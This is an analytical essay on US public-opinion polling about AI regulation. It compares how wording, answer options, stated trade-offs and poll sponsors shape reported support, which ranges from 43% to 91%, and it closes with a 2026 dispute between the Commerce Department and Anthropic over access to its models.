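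Verasight argues that support for regulating AI is both widespread and bipartisan. In its poll, 65% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents want AI significantly regulated. Pharmaceuticals are the only other industry on the list that most Republicans want significantly regulated. Republican legislators therefore can't dismiss the demand for AI regulation as coming only from Democrats.

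Support is also stronger among people who vote. Of those who voted in the 2024 general election, 59% want significant regulation, compared with 50% of those who did not. Among primary voters, 71% do, the highest share of any group in the survey. Verasight concludes that legislators depend on these people's votes, so surveys of all adults "may understate the regulatory pressure that politicians face". The evidence for this comes mainly from primary voters, since registered voters gave nearly the same answers as all adults. In a district that one party always wins, the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress, so a legislator there has good reason to care what primary voters think.

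The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) makes a similar argument about places where the general election is close. The institute ran two polls of likely voters, one in ten toss-up House districts and one in eight states, most of which had competitive Senate races. In both, 81% preferred "guardrails" on AI, and no more than 8% preferred no regulation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the institute's sister organization, took this as a message from voters that "we need AI legislation now".

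The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, argues from the number of polls. Gallup, Pew, Fox News, YouGov and Quinnipiac are unlikely to have all made the same mistake in their questions. Public Citizen concludes that any lawmaker aligned with the AI industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". Five of the roughly two dozen polls it lists come from the AI Policy Institute, so its evidence is less independent than it looks. Its claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" also goes further than the polls, because most were about rules and worries, and few included questions about whether anyone should build AI at all.

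Congress had passed no nationwide AI law by the time of the Verasight poll, which is odd if voters want rules this much. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) explains this by arguing that public support often comes years before legislation, and gives marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. Two of these examples partly weaken the argument, because the United States still has neither universal health insurance nor term limits for members of Congress. They show that politicians can also disappoint a majority for decades.

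Advocates have an answer to the common complaint that respondents to such polls never hear the other side. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute gave voters the cases for and against regulation and made them choose, and the option with required safeguards won all six comparisons. The institute concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question, with support ranging from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. This suggests a more careful version of the first reading, which doesn't need the 91% figure and relies only on a majority supporting rules however the pollster asks.

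Other surveys have tested the argument that regulation would have drawbacks. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation, but still favored five proposals under consideration in Congress. Its director, Steven Kull, said that people are wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use" of AI. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, the pollster Swartz (2026) addresses a warning from President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz that the country could lose its technological lead because of regulation. Most voters in the Change Research survey chose stricter rules even when the question mentioned that risk.

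Another complaint is that people want rules because AI is unfamiliar and they fear it. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* reports that daily users of AI are much more optimistic about it than other voters, yet overwhelmingly believe that some regulation is necessary. This is a good answer to that complaint, but a weaker one to the claim that voters know little about AI policy, because someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing anything about the law.

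The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to word every question as neutrally as possible. Several respondents complained that the wording favored the AI industry. The institute also reports that Americans are willing to vote against candidates because of their position on AI, which is the claim politicians would care about most.

### The case that the figure overstates the demand

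On the second reading, the answers may show little more than general approval of regulation, because voters had to pick a level of it without hearing what the rules would be or what they would cost, and without a way to refuse. A politician who relied on those answers could find the support gone once a real bill made the costs clear. Survey researchers, journalists and think tanks have raised parts of this argument against AI polls in general, but no single author makes the whole case, and no critic seems to have criticized the Verasight poll by name.

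Pollsters can check this with a trade-off question, which names a downside of the policy and asks whether people still want it. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, in which people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a starker result from a Politico poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Since people disagreed about slowing down even when most saw such a risk, a 91% total from a question that named no downsides is weak evidence of what voters would accept.

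In the FIRE survey, about 28% of voters said that government rules on material made or altered with AI would make them less likely to post on social media. FIRE argues that rules meant to protect the public could end up silencing it. But respondents were guessing how they would behave in a hypothetical situation, so the 28% figure is no more reliable than the support for regulation it is supposed to undercut.

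A month before Verasight's report appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticized a Blue Rose Research survey on AI in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if jobs disappear. ITIF calls this a false choice, arguing that technology that raises productivity also raises living standards. It also objects that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% who think a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and played down the nearly even split between optimists and pessimists.

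Verasight's question on regulation contains no such loaded language, so ITIF's main complaint doesn't apply to it. The complaint about headlines does apply, at least to anyone who reports the 91% without the 57%. ITIF's criticism also raises a problem for the second reading, because mentioning a downside doesn't automatically make a question fair. The pollster still decides which downside to mention and how to describe it.

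Survey researchers worry more about what respondents understand. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, and that many surveys assume people are familiar with AI instead of checking. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes public support as "generally high but conditional" and knowledge of existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, as limited. Some people favor legal restrictions in principle but think existing efforts go too far, and Verasight's three answer options could not distinguish them from other respondents.

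Even the term "AI" may be too vague. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, repeated an earlier poll with 500 US adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they were judging different things. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, similarly said that support for universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, depends on whether people imagine $50,000 or $15,000. Verasight's poll has the same problem because it didn't define "significant regulation".

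Lundgren and Tallberg agree with part of this objection but not with its conclusion. They write that most studies measure general attitudes to AI instead of preferences between concrete regulatory choices. But when they had people choose between specific designs, respondents, including Americans, favored safety over innovation. They conclude that US policy doesn't match what Americans want.

The last objection is that sincere opinions about AI may still not decide votes. Elections depend on issue priority, which is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. Dreksler and colleagues caution that you cannot tell from a person's attitude to AI how likely it is to affect their political behavior. Only 7% of the survey questions in their database dealt with behavior.

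Jain's (2026) article in the magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue.

The evidence from Jain, the magazine's director of political data, supports the second reading for now, but he thinks the first could still come true. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed abortion rights, polls gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Jain thinks opinion on AI could move as suddenly once people feel the effects, and says that anyone who claims to know the political implications now "is lying, honestly".

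### Who pays for the polls

Most of the groups that commission polls on AI want something from the result. The AI Policy Institute says it educates politicians and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and its sister organization lobbies for a policy agenda. According to ITIF, Blue Rose was looking for messages about AI that would increase support for Democrats. Verasight profits from attention, but it did not take an outside sponsor's side in its April report.

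The biggest spender on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $75 million by June and that its mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI. The group commissioned its own poll from RMG Research. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that 52% of the 1,000 registered voters polled expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. The group believes that wider use of AI will counter the "AI-doomer" mood in other surveys.

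Those figures are about AI's impact and do not contradict a demand for regulation. Leading the Future does not campaign against all rules, either. It wants national standards, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes plans by its offshoot, Build American AI, to run ads for federal rather than state regulation. Much of the fight between the groups is therefore about whether federal or state rules would apply, and the 91% figure does not resolve that dispute.

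The sponsors' interests show in their questions. TechNet, a tech industry association, asked voters about a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws making it harder to win the race against China, and 67% were concerned (*National AI Attitudes Toplines Document*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In a poll cited by Public Citizen, it and YouGov asked about using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI, and 57% were against it. Both results could be accurate, because a voter can dislike both a patchwork of laws and Congress stopping the states.

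AI companies also take different sides. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes a contest between Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Public First Action, which is partly funded by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Both groups polled the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind an AI safety bill, was a candidate. Public First Action's poll had Bores first with 20%, while the poll from Leading the Future, which was paying for attack ads against him, had him third with 11%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 9-point gap unless the samples were very small. A group can also commission several polls and publish only the one it likes, so a published poll from either side may be accurate and still mislead.

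### Where the readings part

Which reading of the 91% is right depends most on whether support holds up when the question is worded differently or names a cost. The first reading would be stronger if majorities still want rules when they can choose "none", and when the question mentions slower innovation or a lost lead over China. The second would be stronger if support falls below half, or if it varies widely depending on which cost the question mentions. A drop from 91% to, say, 65% would discredit the headline but still leave a clear majority for regulation.

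Voters might also want strong rules but disagree on which ones. Majority support for the same specific measures, and for someone to enforce them, would favor the first reading. The second would be more likely if voters agreed on wanting "regulation" but not on what it should require, or if they distrusted every possible enforcer. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* gives some reason to expect such distrust, since it reports that people trust neither tech companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. In Verasight's poll, just 28% said the government should be primarily responsible for AI safety.

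Verasight's claim that polls of all adults understate the pressure holds only if active voters differ from other adults. If other pollsters find the same gap, and it remains after they allow for age and party, politicians have more reason to worry than ordinary polls suggest. If the gap disappears, that part of the first reading fails, but the majority for significant regulation could still be real.

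The effect on votes is the hardest to measure, because candidates win and lose for many reasons. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that by July 2026, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Evidence that voters reward supporters of regulation, or punish its opponents, would favor the first reading, especially in races where the candidates differ on little else. If AI stays near the bottom of voters' priorities and a candidate's position on it makes no visible difference, the second reading describes elections better, even if most voters sincerely want strong rules.

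## Whether support holds when the question changes

Verasight did not give voters an option to reject regulation or mention any drawbacks. Other pollsters have offered that option, mentioned a drawback, or presented the arguments on both sides. They found support ranging from 43% to 91%, and much of that variation comes from the wording.

### More regulation, or enough already

YouGov has asked the same question about AI since 2023, so its series is the best record of change. It asks, "Overall, do you think the following industry should...?" The answers run from "be much more regulated" to "be much less regulated", with "have no change in regulation" in the middle and a "not sure" option. Each respondent rates about half the industries, chosen at random.

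In February 2023, 33% of adult citizens wanted AI to be much more regulated and 25% wanted it somewhat more regulated, a total of 58% (YouGov, *Regulation of Industries*, 2023). The total rose to 72% in September 2024 (YouGov, *Regulation of Industries*, 2024) and was 71% in August 2025 and 79% in March 2026. The table compares AI with three other industries that Verasight also included.

| Wanted more regulation of | February 2023 | September 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
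|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 58% | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Social media | 57% | 60% | 61% | 69% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 64% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Airlines | 52% | 55% | 56% | 52% |

The total for AI rose by 21 points in three years. Only the total for social media moved in the same direction, by 12 points, while those for pharmaceuticals and airlines ended almost where they began. So Americans did not simply become more supportive of regulation in general.

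Most of the increase in demand for more AI regulation came before September 2024, as the share wanting no change fell from 16% to 8% and the share wanting less regulation fell from 10% to 5%. The "not sure" group barely shrank. AI's reputation improved between 2023 and mid-2025, so demand for more rules grew even as people became less worried about the technology. This is evidence against the idea that the demand is only a reaction to bad news about AI.

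The latest rise, from 71% to 79%, is less certain. In August 2025 YouGov interviewed 1,108 people but asked only 512 of them the AI question. Its stated margin of ±4.2 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 2, which gives a margin of around ±5.5 points for the 71%. Chance could account for part of the 8-point rise, but not plausibly for the 14-point change between 2023 and 2024, when the samples were larger.

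In February 2023, similar shares of Republicans (35%) and Democrats (32%) wanted AI much more regulated. By September 2024, the shares were 37% and 61%. The gap looked smaller in August 2025, when 44% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats held this view, but those two figures are each based on only about 150 people.

A poll for the news service The Center Square (2026) found voters much more divided. From 1 to 4 June 2026, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 registered voters whether there was too little, too much or about the right amount of government regulation of AI. Of these voters, 45% said too little, 23% said about right, 13% said too much and 18% were not sure. Among Republicans, 37% said too little, compared with 53% of Democrats.

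Center Square's 45% is far below YouGov's 79%. Uncertainty explains little of the gap, since 14% were also unsure in YouGov's August 2025 survey. The answer scale may explain more, because YouGov offers two answers favoring more regulation and Center Square's poll had one. Someone who mildly favors more rules can choose "somewhat more" in YouGov's poll but might choose "about right" in Center Square's. The scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because 50% of YouGov's respondents chose "much more" in August 2025.

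The rest may arise because people need some idea of how much regulation there is before they can say there is too little. Mike Noble, who founded the polling firm, said that more people were unsure about this question than about many others in the survey, and that many "haven't made up their minds about it". A voter who has heard politicians argue about AI for years could reasonably assume that some law already exists.

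Two other polls suggest that the Center Square figure is somewhat low. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say* (2026) reports a majority for that view in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to write new AI regulations. Still, about a third of the voters in the Center Square poll thought AI had enough regulation or too much.

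### Government rules or the free market

Some pollsters ask people to choose for or against regulation, without asking how much they want. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* covers a survey of 1,074 likely voters (people the pollster expects to vote) on 16, 17 and 20 September 2026. Of these, 64% said the government needs to regulate AI, 26% said it needs to stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and 10% were not sure.

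This comes close to adding the "no" option missing from Verasight's question, and opposition is higher than the 8% to 10% who rejected regulation in the AI Policy Institute and Fox News polls. That is probably because "no regulation" sounds reckless, while letting the free market decide is a familiar political principle that people can support without thinking much about AI.

Some of Rasmussen's 26% would presumably have chosen "some regulation" on Verasight's scale, because a person can prefer markets and still accept a few rules. But the lack of a "no" option may have mattered more than the other polls implied. When Rasmussen Reports asked in March 2026, the month of Verasight's interviews, 61% wanted regulation, which is much closer to Verasight's 57% for significant regulation than to its 91%. The 3-point increase from March to September is small enough to be chance.

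Support was higher, at 74%, when Harris pollsters working for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies asked voters about having a bipartisan government agency regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported the result on 2 October. The word "bipartisan" reassures people who would otherwise worry about the other party running the agency, so the 74% may partly measure how much voters like the parties working together.

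A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 asked how important it was that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems. Of those polled, 74% said it was very important and 17% said it was somewhat important, for a total of 91%, the same as Verasight's headline figure. Only 7% chose not so important or not important at all.

But a guardrail doesn't have to be a law. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police their own safety, including through outside assessments of their models. Someone who supports that arrangement and opposes new federal rules could still say guardrails are very important. The 91% is good evidence that people want some control over AI, but weaker evidence that they want regulation.

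### When rules have a price

The drawback pollsters mention most often is slower development. In the same survey, Quinnipiac University found that 86% favored and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article about this poll, adds that 81% put safety before innovation.

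Mentioning a slowdown seems to reduce support for the policy very little. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems, and 86% accepted slower development in exchange for standards. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but any large effect should have shown up.

Many people do not consider slower AI development a drawback. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac University poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A question that includes "even if it slows down AI development" therefore tests whether people value speed, and most apparently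 don't. For those who want slower development, the phrase describes an extra benefit.

Fox News (2026) found a similar majority with a milder question. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 80% said AI regulations should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% said promoting innovation. The sample came from a voter file, like Verasight's, but most respondents spoke to live interviewers, so the result doesn't depend on an online panel.

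Support depends on the phrase "public interest", which hardly anyone opposes. Both answers also assume there will be regulations and differ only on their purpose. The poll gives a better idea of how many people put innovation first when they have to choose, and that share varies by age. Among voters under 30, 66% chose the public interest, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

Losing to China would be a more serious drawback of regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China in AI was important, according to Claims Journal, which notes that it was unclear how people would rank this against safety. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry between countries, also found that Americans wanted the US to advance in AI while keeping rules on safety and data security. Because most people want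 both progress and safety rules, the useful polls are those that make them choose between the two.

The most favorable result for regulation came from a Fox News poll in December 2025. Balara reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters could choose the careful approach and still expect the United States to lead, because nobody told them it would mean falling behind.

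Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might give China the lead in AI. On this question too, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker than Democrats'. Swartz found much the same in March 2025, when the stated risk was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China down, so they were not indifferent to the competition.

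Regulation had less support in a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March, a week before Verasight's interviews. Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation, 33% chose imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23% were not sure.

This question's wording is less favorable to regulation than it looks, because the second answer describes what could go wrong with strict rules, while the first doesn't describe what could go wrong without them. If the pollster had added to the first answer that unregulated AI might help someone build a biological weapon, the 43% would almost certainly have been higher.

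The Napolitan News Service and Change Research results are also closer than they seem. Swartz describes the Change Research question as a forced choice, whereas the Napolitan poll allowed people to be unsure. Among Napolitan respondents who chose a side, 57% saw too little regulation as the bigger risk. Both polls therefore suggest that a modest majority of voters who choose a side favor stricter rules, though many in the Napolitan poll were unsure.

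The main counterexample is the Politico poll, in which Americans were split on whether to slow AI development if that might mean falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead, according to Goddard. The question was about slowing down rather than about rules, and someone can favor safety tests while believing that companies could pass them quickly. Still, the poll shows that the clear majorities for going slower disappear when a rival could benefit.

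### After hearing both sides

A poll question that names one downside in half a sentence doesn't give respondents a full counterargument. The AI Policy Institute tried to address this by including counterarguments in its June 2026 poll. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

A ban is the strictest form of regulation, so the 21% who preferred one can't be added to the 8% to measure resistance to regulation. The 66% also shouldn't be read as the limit of support for regulation, because respondents couldn't choose fewer rules in that comparison.

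In a third pairing, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban, lasting until research proved the systems safe. Sixty-three percent chose the ban, 17% chose no regulation and 20% were not sure. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose a ban. The institute interprets the 63% mostly as unwillingness to leave AI unregulated.

A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but not how many would support the winner on its own, or how strongly. The 78% of voters who preferred standards to nothing may not want standards very much.

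The institute's description of the losing option also matters. It presented standards as protection against extreme risks, but its case for no regulation was only that users should bear all responsibility for illegal activity, which is not the strongest argument against regulation. In the institute's other questions, where the alternative was a "light touch" or a focus on the opportunities of AI, support for oversight fell to 68% or 69% and opposition rose to about 20%, much closer to Rasmussen's 64% and 26%.

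The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation made the most thorough attempt at a fair survey in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 1,202 adults took the survey, which lasted about 20 minutes. It began with background on AI, including its expected benefits and the harm it has already done. Respondents then read arguments for and against each proposal and rated how convincing each argument was before judging the proposal.

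One proposal would require tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. A program that failed would not be approved for general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides and ending with one against.

On average, 82% of respondents found an argument for testing convincing, and 63% found an argument against it convincing. Those shares add up to 145%, so on average at least 45% must have found both arguments in a pair convincing. The strongest argument against testing, which 69% found convincing, was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Other arguments against it were that testing would slow innovation and raise prices, and that the market would solve the problem without government help.

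After considering arguments on both sides, 79% of voters favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. The arguments for and against testing differed more in how strongly they convinced voters than in how many they convinced. On average, about 41% found an argument for testing *very* convincing, compared with 21% for an argument against. Republicans found every argument against testing at least as convincing as Democrats did, and usually more so, but 84% of them still favored the proposal, compared with 81% of Democrats.

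Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Of all adults, 70% gave it more than 5, 15% exactly 5 and 15% less. Some of the 79% may therefore have been lukewarm, but not many. Independents were less enthusiastic, with 63% in favor and 52% rating it above 5.

This is strong evidence against the claim that support collapses when people hear the other side, but it has some gaps. The Program for Public Consultation did not ask people whether they supported testing until it had presented the arguments, so the survey can't show how many changed their minds. The survey's introduction compared the tests to those for new drugs, which probably raised support, and people who finish a 20-minute survey may be more patient with government procedures than the average voter. A political campaign would also repeat one or two attacks for months instead of giving each side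 equal space.

### How much the sponsor matters

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports an October 2025 survey of 1,700 registered voters. In it, 79% said AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, 10% said they should not, and 10% were unsure. In the published results, this question follows one asking whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they read those examples just before answering.

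Yet the 79% is the same as in the Maryland survey, where people had also read five arguments against testing. The two proposals differ, so the match could be a coincidence. But if the list of disasters had created most of the support, the Maryland figure should have been clearly lower. Opposition was twice as high in the Maryland survey, at 20% compared with 10%, perhaps because it had no "unsure" option and perhaps because the counterarguments persuaded some people.

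Sponsors may have more influence through the policies they ask about. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, the Quinnipiac poll included slowing down as another option, and only 30% chose to stop development until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated.

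Those two results are compatible because many people will agree to a pause if a pollster proposes it, but choose something milder if that is also an option. The AI Policy Institute's figures for a ban show the same pattern. Supporters and opponents of a pause can each truthfully publish a result that favors their side.

Wording can just as easily favor opponents of regulation. The Napolitan News Service question attached a frightening consequence only to strict rules, and the Rasmussen Reports question made the absence of rules sound like a principle. The slant need not be deliberate, since both organizations pay for their own polls and had no client who needed a particular answer.

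Sponsorship is also a poor predictor of the size of the result. The highest figure for guardrails comes from Quinnipiac, a university that isn't campaigning on the issue, and is above the AI Policy Institute's range of 59% to 78%. Removing every poll by an advocacy group would leave the highest and lowest results overall unchanged. Comparing the alternatives to regulation that respondents could choose is more useful.

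### Why the totals run from 43% to 91%

The table lists the main results in order of support. "Against" includes everyone who chose the alternative in the second column. The last column leaves out people who chose neither side.

| Poll and sample | Alternative to regulation | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Guardrails are not important | 91% | 7% | 2% | 93% |
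| Quinnipiac University, same poll | No required standards, when standards may slow development | 86% | 9% | 5% | 91% |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Promoting innovation first | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| Demand Progress, October 2025, 1,700 registered voters | No duty to prove safety | 79% | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025, 1,202 adults | Opposing tests, after ten arguments | 79% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
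| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| YouGov, August 2025, 512 adults | No change, or less regulation | 71% | 15% | 14% | 83% |
| Rasmussen Reports, September 2026, 1,074 likely voters | The free market | 64% | 26% | 10% | 71% |
| The Center Square, June 2026, 2,585 registered voters | Regulation is about right, or too much | 45% | 36% | 18% | 56% |
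| Napolitan News Service, March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43% | 33% | 23% | 57% |

People who are unsure account for about a quarter of the spread. The two polls with the lowest support also have the most people in the "neither" column, and leaving those people out raises the lowest result from 43% to 56% while barely changing the highest. The gap between the two shrinks from 48 points to 37.

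Most of the remaining difference seems to depend on how attractive the alternative is. When the alternative is simply a refusal, such as no regulation or no duty to prove safety, between 7% and 10% choose it. By comparison, 19% choose innovation, 26% choose the free market, and 33% choose staying ahead of China. In the Center Square poll, 36% were content with the current amount of regulation or wanted less.

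The polls also measure different degrees of support. Calling guardrails important takes very little commitment, while saying that the government has done too little, or that weak rules are more dangerous than a Chinese lead, takes more. A voter could give the pro-regulation answer to the first five questions in the table and the opposite answer to the last one without contradiction. The pollsters also used different samples and asked at different times, so no single row can show exactly how much a phrase changes support.

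Party differences also depend on the wording. In the Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest first, and the AI Policy Institute found a similar 5-point gap when the choice was between standards and no regulation. On whether there is too little government regulation, the gap was 16 points. Republicans seem more willing to support a test or a safety standard than to say that government should have done more. The second may sound to them like a complaint about a Republican administration, but that can't be the whole reason, since YouGov found a 15-point gap on more regulation in September 2024, when a Democrat was president.

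In every row, the pro-regulation answer has more support than its alternative, although its lead ranges from 84 points down to 9 or 10. Few people reject regulation itself. In the polls that clearly offered that option, 7% to 13% wanted no rules, fewer rules or no required standards, close to the 9% who chose "minimal" in Verasight's poll.

Majority support for *strict* regulation is less consistent. It appears in the Change Research poll, and among people with an opinion in the Napolitan poll, but not among all of Napolitan's voters. These two polls also come closest to asking about a sacrifice most Americans would mind, but the loss they describe is to the country, at some point in the future. None of the questions in the table describes a loss to respondents themselves, such as a more expensive service or a medical tool that arrives two years late. The closest is the Maryland argument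 that businesses would pass the cost of testing on to consumers. Most people found that argument convincing but still voted for the tests afterward.

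## Which rules voters want and whom they trust to enforce them

In the April poll, 91% of voters wanted the government to regulate AI, yet only 28% said the government should be primarily responsible for AI safety. The largest group, 43%, named the companies developing the technology. Another 26% chose an independent or third-party body, and 4% gave another answer.

Since 72% of voters did not choose the government, at least 63% must have wanted government regulation but named someone else. At least half of those who wanted *significant* regulation also named someone else. The two answers can be consistent.

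### What "responsible" can mean

In many industries, companies are responsible for their products' safety under rules the government enforces. A drug company runs the trials of a new medicine, and patients can sue if it harms them, but the company needs federal approval to sell it. Someone who wants the same arrangement for AI could choose both "significant regulation" and "the companies".

Other voters may have named the companies for the opposite reason, because they want the government to leave safety to the people who understand the technology. Verasight asked, "Who should be primarily responsible for the safety of artificial intelligence?", and the answers don't separate these two groups. "Responsible" could mean building a safe system, writing the rules, checking that companies follow them, or paying for any damage. A voter might want a different body to do each of these jobs, but could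 choose only one answer.

It is doubtful that voters who named the companies in April meant that they trusted them, although Verasight discusses the answers that way in its April report. Voters under 30 were more likely than average to name the companies (47%). But in a survey Verasight ran in June, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and the most likely to want the government to have the final say in safety disputes. Many of the young voters who named the companies probably meant that companies should answer for what they build.

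Pollsters get clearer results when they ask about one job at a time. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. Respondents could choose several answers about who should do each job. For writing the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% wanted AI companies to write shared rules, and 16% wanted each company to write its own. For testing AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

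In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the April poll, companies had led the government by 15 points. A likely explanation is that many voters think the government should set standards and companies should meet them. The institute's interest in the result and the lack of an independent body among the answers hardly seem enough to explain such a large reversal.

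### Three rules with broad support

Respondents to the April poll could take "regulation" to mean almost anything, but two months later Verasight asked about specific rules. Its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,690 adults interviewed on 18 and 19 June.

| Proposed rule | Strongly support | Support | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
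| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 55% | 34% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent evaluators must review the most powerful systems before deployment | 53% | 36% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| The federal government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 45% | 36% | 81% | 83% | 80% |

(The total for the last rule is 80% in a later summary, because of rounding.)

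These results are better evidence for the first reading than the 91% figure is. People who supported the rules had at least some idea of what the rules would require, and the parties were never more than 4 points apart.

However, respondents again could not answer "not sure". When the AI Policy Institute offered that answer in the same month, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, 13% opposed it and 16% were not sure. Among those who took a side, support was about 85%, close to the 89% in the table. Most people with an opinion seem to want outside checks, but perhaps one in six has no opinion.

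The least popular of the three rules is the only one that mentions the government. Nineteen percent of voters opposed it, compared with about 11% for each of the other two, and strong support was 8 to 10 points lower. Voters may be wary of federal power, or they may think blocking a product is harsher than publishing a test result.

The phrase "found to pose a risk" also makes this rule easy to accept. Every powerful system poses some risk, so someone must decide whether a system is dangerous and how much danger is too much. The question leaves out that decision, which a company and the government are most likely to disagree about.

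### When the government and a company disagree

Such a disagreement began six days before the interviews, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The company responded by withdrawing both models from every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which the company considered a minor problem. The government partly relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it a few days later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

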